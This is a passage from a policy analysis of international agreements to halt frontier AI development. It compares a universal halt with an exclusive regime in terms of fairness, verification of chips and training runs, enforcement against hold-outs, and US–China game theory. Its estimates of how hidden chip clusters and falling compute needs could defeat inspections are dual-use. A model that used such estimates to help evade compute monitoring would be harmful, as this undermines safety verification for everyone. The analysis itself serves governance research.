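A government might think an exclusive regime just as safe as a halt and still object to a rule that exempts its rival. Buchanan and Keohane thought people disagree too much about fairness to base a shared standard on it, so anyone who claims equal restraint is fairer has to say what would be equal.

The rules of a halt are equal if the same prohibitions bind every state. Its effects are equal if states gain and lose in similar proportion. Control over it is equal if every state has a similar say in changing the rules and deciding when the halt ends. An arrangement can have one kind of equality without the others. A worldwide ban on deep-sea fishing would bind both Norway and Nepal, but only Norway would lose a catch, because Nepal is landlocked. If Norway alone could lift the ban, the two countries would have equal rules but unequal control.

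### Four kinds of state under each regime

The United States leads in frontier AI, and China follows closely. South Korea and India are middle powers with some chips or talent, while Malawi is a poor state with very little of either. The table is based on a halt that follows MIRI's draft agreement and an exclusive regime that follows Forethought's proposal, in which the leader runs the regime, admits some middle powers and pays outsiders a share of the profits.

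| State | Regime | Rule | Main effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Halt | May not build | Gives up further progress and the income from new models | Council seat and veto |
| Leader | Exclusive regime | May build | Gains most and chooses how much risk to take | Largest vote |
| Close follower | Halt | May not build | Gives up the chance to catch up, but its rival stops too | Council seat and veto |
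| Close follower | Exclusive regime | May not build | Falls further behind its rival | None |
| Middle power | Halt | May not build | Loses some research and chip sales | No seat at first |
| Middle power | Exclusive regime | May build only inside the project, if admitted | Shares in the profits, with a larger share if admitted | Minority vote if admitted |
| Poor state | Halt | May not build | Loses no project of its own, but waits longer for new medicines and growth | No seat |
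| Poor state | Exclusive regime | May not build | Receives a small share of the profits and bears the project's risk | None |

A halt applies rules more equally than an exclusive regime does, but whether it is also fairer in its effects and in who has control depends on the state. A state close behind the leader, such as China, has the most to gain from choosing a halt over an exclusive regime. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt would stop that gap from growing, while a US-led project would keep widening it.

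Middle powers might disagree about which regime they prefer. South Korea and the Netherlands would be founding members of Forethought's project, so they might do better inside it than under a halt. India would not be a founder, despite its many AI researchers. The difference in rules hardly matters for Malawi, because nobody there could train a frontier model under either regime. Its people have more reason to care about the danger they face, the benefits that reach them and whether anyone asks for their consent.

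### Reciprocity, risk and monopoly

The argument from reciprocity is that a government that tells others to stop should also stop its own laboratories, unless it can show that they are much safer. METR's reviews suggest that nobody can show this yet. The government could reply that the excluded states had agreed to the exemption in return for a share of the benefits. That would be a good answer if they had been free to refuse, but a government that would lose its supply of AI chips by refusing has little freedom to do so. MIRI's coalition would put similar pressure on states that stayed out of a halt, but its members would at least accept the limits they imposed on others.

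A second argument is that no state should profit from a risk that it imposes on everyone else. People accept some risks from others because they impose similar risks themselves, as drivers do. An exclusive regime lacks this symmetry. Under Forethought's division of shares, Americans would have roughly 150 times as large a stake per person as people in an outside country, although a catastrophe could kill people in both. Outsiders would gain more than their shares suggest, since they would also benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods, but no share of the profits could compensate people killed by the project.

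This argument weakens if the permitted project is very safe, but the objection to a permanent monopoly remains just as strong. Even a perfectly reliable superintelligence could give its owners an economic and military lead that nobody else could ever close, and people born later in excluded states would inherit a settlement their governments had never accepted. A halt would leave open the question of who, if anyone, should hold such a lead. But if the halt ended with a single global project controlled by a few governments, it would only have delayed the monopoly.

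### Would a halt freeze today's advantages?

States that are behind could object that a halt would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Under MIRI's draft, xAI could keep running Grok 4, which was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new model. A newcomer could not train an equivalent model until better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 500. At the recent rate of improvement, that would take almost six years. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, it would take more than 50 years.

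The draft would also make it harder to build a national chip industry. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start now to keep advanced chipmaking in "a small group of countries", which would make chips easier to track. Under the agreement, every transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, would need the Technical Body's approval, and member governments would have to give it at least 14 days' notice. Established companies would keep their chips, customers and experienced staff, while a country without them would need permission to import chips.

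A halt might also preserve the advantage of people whose languages AI already handles well. Adegoke (2026) reported in *AI’s uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the lack of African languages in large language models had become a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. If developers stopped training large models now, speakers of those languages might be left with systems that serve them badly.

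The compute limits would leave room to fix much of this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment. Training an openly released 70-billion-parameter model further on 20 billion fragments of African-language text would therefore take about 8 × 10^21 operations (FLOP). That is just below the draft treaty's approval threshold, and 16 H100 chips could do it in a week or two. A shortage of digital text would probably be a bigger obstacle than the treaty.

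Like a halt, an exclusive regime would hold outsiders where they are, but it would let the permitted states move further ahead. The complaint that a halt freezes existing advantages is therefore a poor reason to prefer an exclusive regime. It is a better reason to prefer a slowdown such as Plan A, which would let some followers catch up.

Supporters of a halt can also point out that useful AI would remain available. allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) describes three uses that don't need a new frontier model: a Kenyan farmer gets planting advice on a basic phone, a Nigerian teacher uses a chatbot to help students catch up in mathematics, and South African tax officials use data analysis to choose whom to audit.

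However, permission to use existing AI does not guarantee access to it. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A hospital in Nairobi that depended on one of these models would have lost it because of a decision in Washington. Openly released models are safer to depend on, because users who have downloaded them can keep running them.

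Access to AI is also of limited use to countries that lack the means to run it. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for access to AI and for finance for computing, energy and skills. If members shared computing clusters, as MIRI suggests, that would meet part of this demand. The coalition could go further by reserving some new chips for countries that have few, provided that those countries kept larger clusters in monitored sites.

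### Who would pay most for the delay?

A ban on frontier training would cost Malawi almost nothing directly, but its people could lose more from a long halt than Americans would. Suppose new frontier models would raise a poor country's growth from 4% to 6% a year. After a ten-year halt, incomes would be about 17% lower than they would have been without it. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year would feel that loss far more than someone who lives on $80,000. Delays to new treatments could also do the most harm where people are sickest and hospitals are weakest.

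These losses depend on whether the benefits of frontier AI would reach poor countries. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, although doctors already have drugs that cure it. Better AI might make treatment cheaper to deliver, but poor countries would still need money for clinics and roads.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes two futures for the Global South (the world's developing countries). In one, artificial general intelligence makes expert advice, education and health care cheap everywhere, and poor countries quickly overcome obstacles that have held them back for generations. In the other, the new economy leaves out much of their population. These people stay in informal work and cannot get the credit, insurance and government services that AI increasingly runs. A halt would delay the first future, which would be a serious loss,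 but it would also delay the second.

Under an exclusive regime, the permitted states would have a lot of influence over the future. The regime could bring medicines to Malawi sooner than a halt would, but Malawi would depend on other states' goodwill to get them, because the members of a project like Forethought's could vote to cut a country off.

Age also matters, because about half of Africa's people are under 20. Most of them could expect to outlive a 20-year halt and benefit from what followed, and they have more years of life to lose in a catastrophe than older people do. But people who are seriously ill today could still die because of the delay, and a government that supported a halt on their behalf would owe them more than a promise of future benefits. It could press richer members to pay for existing medicines and for specialised medical AI, which the draft would still allow.

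### What governments and researchers outside the leading states want

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". Their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only non-military AI, also warned that if a few actors controlled AGI, inequality could worsen and other countries could come to depend on them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not be a privilege for the few, according to D’Auria.

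These objections apply more clearly to an exclusive regime than to a halt. An exclusive regime would deny most countries a right that a few kept, whereas a halt would limit the same part of that right for everyone. But the BRICS leaders also want easier access to AI technology and its critical components, and strict chip controls would make that access harder. Their statement also represents China, so it isn't only the position of countries that are behind in AI.

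More recent statements also emphasise development. In a declaration adopted in September 2026, BRICS leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development for all (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The South Centre calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and wants governments to make the sharing of knowledge and technology mandatory. That demand would conflict with MIRI's research ban when the shared knowledge concerned new ways to train general-purpose AI.

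South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, shared this emphasis and also worried about the pace of AI. At the September summit he repeated developers' warnings that future systems might be difficult to control. He also agreed with Amodei that AI companies should face external checks, according to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reported that he wanted investment in developing countries' own AI capacity and safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable. This position is closer to a regulated slowdown that others can join than to a halt or an exclusive regime.

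Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether the focus on development goes too far. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi said that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) said the summit challenged earlier meetings' narrow focus on safety, but questioned what the declaration would mean for governance led by the Global South. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, was much more critical, objecting that the declaration treated AI as inevitable and left less room to discuss necessary limits on its development and use.

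Some groups want a moratorium on particular uses of AI. CIPESA, a digital-rights organisation based in Uganda, published the full text of a civil-society statement calling for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that endanger human rights, such as spyware, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. MIRI's halt would leave many such systems in use, because it mainly restricts the training of new models. Richard Seymour's essay *The extinction pitch* takes the criticism further. Its summary on Africa Is a Country's *AI* page describes extinction warnings as a distraction from the damage AI already does.

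The coalitions behind the civil-society statement also have a different idea of equality. According to Third World Network, they want AI cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The principle comes from environmental agreements and means that all countries share a duty but richer ones should do more. Applied to a halt, it would suggest that equal rules are only a starting point. The leading states might also have to stop first, pay for inspections and compensate poorer members for some of their losses.

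There is little evidence of governments' views on a frontier halt itself. Neither the BRICS leaders' 2025 statement nor the South Centre's mentions one, and support for a right to develop AI does not show whether a government would accept a limit that also bound the United States and China. India hosted both of the 2026 summits in New Delhi, but their joint declarations are weak evidence of what India would accept on its own. The evidence for South-East Asia is even weaker. BRICS (2025) lists Indonesia as a member and Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam as partners, but these ties reveal little about their views on a halt.

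The record may be thin partly because poor countries have had a limited part in the debate. Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a contribution from Nepal, reports that the UN's dialogue on AI governance paid comparatively little attention to the realities of developing countries, and that communities with poor internet access often cannot fully understand how AI might affect them. The silence of poor countries' governments is therefore not a sign that they consent to either regime.

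### Who could change the rules?

MIRI's draft is least equal in who controls the agreement, because only the United States and China would sit on the Council at first. They could invite other states to some discussions. Any party could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could decide whether to amend the agreement.

The two governments could therefore agree to exempt a joint project of their own without anyone else's consent, which would turn an equal halt into an exclusive regime. A state that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would take little from Malawi, but South Korea could lose one of its main industries. The Council, which acts by consensus, would also judge disputes, so the United States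 and China could probably each block a ruling against themselves.

There are reasons to give these two countries a veto over joining or relaxing the halt. They would give up the most frontier development and, as Council members, would pay for the coalition's regular budget, and an agreement that either of them rejected would be of little use. But these reasons do not justify letting the two relax the halt alone, since people everywhere would bear the risk if they did so too soon.

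Some governments may also dislike having to trust either power. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said his country would align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI*). Under the draft, South Africa would have to accept rules that both powers controlled. The South Centre would regard that as illegitimate because it thinks the Global South must have an equal voice. Narayanan and Danish (2026) also call for the equitable inclusion of the Global South in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*.

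Scher and colleagues would allow the Council to expand, but mainly to states with significant power or leverage over AI. That would help South Korea more than Malawi. Governments could also reserve seats for regional groups such as the African Union, though a larger Council that needed unanimity would act slowly. To avoid this, they could let a small Council tighten the rules in an emergency but require much wider agreement to raise the compute limit or exempt a project. Middle powers could help design such rules. Amir doubts that they could enforce a pause, but thinks they can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other directly.

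A fixed review would give weaker states another chance to bargain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. States without a Council seat could use the deadline to demand money, access to computing or a larger say.

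The deadline would also help a leading state that wanted to start building again, because it could refuse every proposal and let the halt expire. MIRI's draft, which has no end date, has the opposite problem. Governments could partly avoid both problems by keeping the ban in place and renegotiating the Council's membership and the sharing of benefits every five years.

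## Can a universal halt be verified and enforced?

Fairer rules for a halt would achieve little if governments could secretly break them, and some people who would welcome a halt think governments easily could. About 20 million frontier AI chips are already spread across many countries, and nobody has a complete list of where they are. Anyone can copy a training program or a published model, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. Research is even harder to detect, because a new idea may leave no physical trace until somebody uses it.

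The halt could also tolerate almost no failures. A fishing agreement can work despite a few poachers, but if supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, a single violator who succeeded in building it could kill everyone. MIRI accepts this, saying that one reckless project could nullify the caution and sacrifice of every state that had stopped. Even an unfounded suspicion that a rival was cheating might make the agreement collapse.

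Someone could break the rules without building a superintelligence. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow, so a violator who merely passed that limit might produce nothing new. Creating a new danger would require going beyond today's frontier, which takes far more compute or much better methods. Imperfect enforcement can therefore still work, at least for a while.

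### Finding the chips that already exist

Sales records are the best place to start looking for chips, because most owners bought theirs openly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. After further tracing, about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

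Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, although it used public sources and looked only for large sites. A million chips in one place would be very hard to hide because they would need roughly a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. The main difficulty would be finding smaller sites.

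Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

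A screening method that wrongly flagged 1% of America's 5,427 data centres would give inspectors 54 false leads. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally allow 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. American officials could check the remaining sites themselves, but China would have to trust the results. The Executive Council would have to approve each surprise inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. This is a serious flaw because they are the two countries that most need to check each other.

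Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute needs fall, enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. They can't rule out that a determined government could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. But their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do much better. For sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, no public evidence shows that any method is reliable, and governments would depend heavily on informants and sales records.

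### Tracking new chips

New chips are much easier to control. TSMC dominates production of the processors, only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Monitors could count parts and finished chips at each stage and compare the totals. If the counts did not match, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods are technically sufficient for this task. China is building its own supply chain, though, so monitors would need access there as well as in Taiwan and South Korea.

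Once a chip has left the factory, monitors need to know that it stays where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits to data centres as established but invasive. A less invasive but still novel method times a chip's replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Governments could test this method by using it to enforce export controls before a treaty had to rely on it. It would not find old chips that had never been part of the system.

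If tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would be a one-off task, because nobody could add to a secret stockpile and the chips already in it would gradually wear out.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can reliably verify that a chip is switched off, so shutting down the chips at any declared site is a dependable last resort for enforcing a halt. It is much harder to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model while the chips remain in use.

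Inspectors could check declared work by rerunning a sample of it on equipment they trust and comparing the results. The engineering company Amodo describes its pilot of this method in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and devices that record the data passing between machines. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both accounts come from the developers and describe work in progress, and Amodo's single rack is a tiny part of a large data centre.

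Controls built into the chips could eventually replace many visits. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a government trying to cheat undetected. They hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips in a year or two. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, similarly finds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

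Governments might not have to wait for this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could visit data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Companies already keep most of these records. Under the proposed slowdown, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. A halt would make their job easier, because all frontier training would be forbidden.

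Each country would learn many of the other's trade secrets this way. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal most of them. That may persuade governments to open company laboratories, but probably not military ones. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. Those checks are the least mature part of the system, so secret government data centres are currently the biggest gap in verification.

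A second gap is the use of existing models for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think checking how existing models are used would be much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one, though they don't know how hard. Inspectors inside a company could examine its largest computing jobs and limit how long AI agents run unsupervised, but they could not do this for every published model that someone has already downloaded.

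### How quickly falling compute needs erode the limits

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). A developer could then match the capability of models at today's banned level without seeking approval.

The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers and so run about twice as fast. At the slower speed, a project that would take this cluster four years today would take it two weeks after 4.2 years of progress.

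The next table shows what hidden clusters of different sizes could do at the same speed per chip. Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, represents today's frontier.

| Hidden H100s | Prospects of finding them now | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 with today's methods | Time to match it after four years of threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good | 6 hours | 4 months | 1.4 days |
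| 10,000 | Fairly good | 2 days | 3 years | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 3 weeks | 32 years | 5 months |
| 100 | Poor | 8 months | 320 years | 4 years |
| 16 | Poor | 4 years | 2,000 years | 24 years |

With today's methods, a cluster small enough to be hard to find would take decades to match Grok 4. Four years of unrestricted research would remove most of that delay. Shorter projects would also give inspectors less time to find the site. If they had a 30% chance each year of discovering a site with 10,000 chips, a three-year training run would escape notice about a third of the time, and a two-week run almost 99% of the time. They might still find the site before the run, or after it, but by then the finished model could have been moved.

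The threefold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found improvements of roughly two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a median of about 10 times, but describes this method as unreliable. A hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at a twofold annual rate, 2.6 years at sixfold and little more than a year at sixtyfold.

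Cheaper hardware also makes a halt harder to verify and enforce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run. Combined with threefold yearly gains from better methods, this would cut the cost of a million-dollar training run to $10,000 in about three years.

Some evidence suggests that the decline would be slower under a halt. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations that depend on scale could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. If that is right, a small project may have gained less than the averages suggest, and a limit on the size of training runs might itself slow further gains. But this finding relies partly on extrapolation and does not cover methods found since.

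*The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably fail altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card performing 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a training run the size of Grok 4's would shrink to that level in about 11 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Governments could lower the compute limits each year, but the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers. A halt meant to last for decades therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware.

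### Watching research

A research ban could be useful even if some discoveries continued. If it halved the pace of progress, a hundredfold fall in compute needs would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. At a tenth of the usual pace, it would take 42 years. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another such discovery might come with little warning.

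Funding cuts, publication limits and prosecutions would discourage open research. An unapproved method in a declared training run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Whistleblowers could report other violations, and the draft would offer them and their families asylum.

These measures would cover a community of known researchers better than a scattered one. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Officials might track the leading few thousand, but tracking everyone would require very intrusive surveillance. No existing method could reliably show that a small government team was not working on AI.

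A secret discovery is less dangerous to the halt than a published one. If a government finds a way to build frontier AI with less compute and keeps it secret, only that government can use it, whereas publication would make it available to every company and university. A ban on publication would therefore leave fewer potential violators, but they would include the most powerful states, which are the hardest to inspect or punish.

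### States that refuse to join

MIRI points out that a hold-out state could weaken a halt not only by taking in researchers but also by hosting projects that companies in member states wanted to move abroad. Its own companies would avoid compliance costs and could undercut their competitors, who might then lobby their governments not to join. Monitoring hold-outs would also be most expensive at the beginning, when few members shared the cost.

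MIRI's case for partial adoption depends on participation by the states that have very large numbers of advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, a state outside the agreement would find it almost impossible to make modern AI hardware. Members would also stop that state from renting their chips for banned training, bar their own citizens from helping with such work abroad, and pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue the banned work could face arrest.

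Denying chips would not be enough for long if methods kept improving. A state that refused to join and lost a fifth of its chips each year would have 41% of them left after four years. If methods improved threefold each year, it could do 33 times as much with those chips as with its full stock at the start. MIRI expects a state with little compute to need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage, and evidence that progress depends on scale partly supports this. A halt could therefore reasonably start without Brazil or Vietnam, but not without China or the United States.

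In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that states would rather comply, a more modest aim than perfect enforcement. This would deter a government that weighed the risks and benefits much as its rivals did, but it might not deter one that expected superintelligence to protect it from any punishment. A government that shared MIRI's view of the danger would need little deterring, because it would expect a successful violation to kill its own people too.

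### The danger of war

As a last resort, the draft would let members treat an attack on a superintelligence project as self-defence, even before the project had succeeded. Other members would have promised not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a state that had never joined.

If a state violating the halt had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centre could start a war nearly as terrible as the disaster the attack was meant to prevent. MIRI acknowledges that states might also abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not certain they could stop a violator.

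As compute needs fall, mistaken attacks also become more likely. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to identify and may stand apart from other buildings. A government that suspected a much smaller site would have weaker evidence, and its attack might hit a hospital or a university. Military enforcement would therefore become less reliable and more dangerous as the halt went on, unless the research ban kept compute needs from falling.

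Some measures short of war could be almost as effective. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States or China could respond to a refusal of inspections with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, but it warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. Scher and colleagues mention a less aggressive option, in which new chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. A coalition could then disable a violator's hardware without attacking it. However, the secure controls that these chips would need are not ready, and older chips would not be affected.

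### An exclusive regime has most of the same problems

Keeping outsiders away from the frontier under an exclusive regime requires nearly the same verification and enforcement as a universal halt. Anyone who rejects a halt as unenforceable therefore has to explain why an exclusive regime would be easier to enforce.

| Task | Exclusive regime | Universal halt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding old chips | Search the excluded states | Search every state |
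| Tracking new chips | Supply the permitted project but keep large clusters from outsiders | Keep all large clusters under monitoring |
| Checking use | Inspect large sites outside the project | Inspect all large sites |
| Limiting research | Restrict outsiders and keep the project's discoveries secret | Restrict everyone |
| Acting against hold-outs | Trade measures, sabotage or force | Trade measures, sabotage or force |

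A higher compute limit would be easier to enforce. Ten thousand hidden H100s would need more than six years to pass the 10^27 FLOP limit that Forethought proposes for outsiders, but only two days to pass MIRI's. Governments could gain this advantage without exempting a few states, by applying the higher limit to every state. But every state could then train a model somewhat larger than Grok 4, so the agreement would no longer be a halt.

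A difficulty that both regimes share, such as hidden chips, can even favour a halt. In the earlier example, permitted builders had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and outsiders had a 5% chance of breaking the ban, so a halt was safer if its own chance of failure was below about a third. If hidden chips raised the chance of an outside violation to 20%, that threshold would rise to about 48%. Hidden chips would also make the halt more likely to fail, but the comparison depends only on the difference between the two regimes.

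### Where enforcement would differ

A halt would have to bind the states best able to break it. The United States and China have the most computing power, as well as large intelligence services and nuclear weapons. A US-led exclusive regime would not need Chinese inspectors in American laboratories, which removes one of the hardest parts of verification. It would still have to police China, and the American government would have to stop its own companies from building outside the project. MAGIC's exemption would make verification easier by a smaller amount, because MAGIC would bar both countries from building alone.

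Early detection matters more under a halt, because nobody would have a stronger AI to use against a violator that passed the frontier. Inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. Under an exclusive regime, a permitted builder with an 18-month lead might still be ahead when somebody discovered the violation, which is an advantage if the builder can control its own AI.

Excluded states would also have more reason to cheat, because an exclusive regime would leave them further behind every year. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept even a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. A successful cheat would gain more under a halt, though, because it could take the lead instead of just catching up. Still, fear of falling behind can push a government to cheat even if it has no wish to lead, and an exclusive regime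 would create that fear in every capable state it excluded.

Violations would be easier to recognise under a halt, because nobody would have a good reason to assemble a frontier training team or move 100,000 chips to an undeclared site. Under an exclusive regime, the permitted project would constantly be hiring such people and buying such chips, and inspectors would have to work out which orders were for the project. If an unfamiliar method appeared in an outside laboratory, they would also have to work out whether someone there had invented it or stolen it.

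Finally, leaks from the permitted project could undermine the ban on everyone else. A single leaked method as important as the transformer would bring outsiders almost two years closer to the frontier.

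## Would the leading states accept a halt and keep to it?

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had proposed a halt. Sceptics often explain this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both would keep racing even if each knew the other was willing to stop. But the two governments may instead be in an assurance game, in which each would rather stop as long as the other does.

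### Two games that look alike

Suppose two governments each score the possible outcomes from 0, for a catastrophe, to 100, for being the only one to build superintelligence safely. Each gives 60 to both stopping, 50 to both racing without a catastrophe, and 20 to stopping while its rival races and succeeds. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do.

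If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, every outcome that involves racing loses a tenth of its value. Each cell shows the American score first and the Chinese score second.

| 10% chance of catastrophe | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| United States races | 90, 18 | 45, 45 |

The choice between racing and stopping is a prisoner's dilemma for the United States and China. The United States scores higher by racing whether China stops (90 rather than 60) or races (45 rather than 18). The same is true for China, so both race and score 45, although each would score 60 if both stopped.

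At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the same outcomes give an assurance game:

| 50% chance of catastrophe | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| United States races | 50, 10 | 25, 25 |

The United States now does best by stopping if China stops, since stopping yields 60 and racing yields 50, but it still prefers to race if China races. A halt could therefore last without penalties, but only if each government trusted the other enough. On these numbers, the United States should stop only if it thinks China is more than 60% likely to do the same. If the chance of catastrophe were 80%, that threshold would fall to about 13%.

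Public debate rarely distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the first term because any company or country that slowed down alone would risk defeat, but that is true in both games. In an assurance game, a government that was sure its rival had stopped would stop too, so reliable inspections might be enough to bring about a halt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would keep building, so a halt would also need penalties. In the first table, a penalty would have to take more than 30 points from a violator.

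### How beliefs about catastrophe change the game

With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 40%. Below 40%, a government would rather race for the prize even if it expected its rival to stop.

The threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In the tables, extinction scores only 20 points below losing the race, which is far too small a gap. If extinction scored −400, the threshold would fall to 8%. Amodei's estimated 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe would then be high enough to make a mutual halt the better choice.

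A government that cares less about winning is also easier to persuade. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care and many other sectors, and are not aiming at AGI. If being the only one to build superintelligence were worth 70 to China instead of 100, the original threshold would fall from 40% to about 14%. A halt would also leave China free to spread existing AI through its economy. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence may not be very afraid of it.

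A government's confidence in its own developers makes it less willing to halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He is right that care can reduce the risk. But a government that believes its own laboratories have cut the risk from 50% to 10% has a stronger reason to race, even after its rival has stopped. If it is overconfident, it may turn down a halt that would have served it better.

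An assurance game exists only if both governments are worried. If Washington put the risk at 10% and Beijing at 50%, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing's best response would be to race too. Each government also needs to know that the other is worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that Amodei signed in July. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

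### What leaders asked for in 2026

During the year, a few people proposed a halt, more proposed a slowdown, and many proposed only preparing ways to slow down or stop later.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping gave the AI race little attention when they met in Beijing in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. Anthropic was asking for preparations for a halt, and it kept building AI in the meantime.

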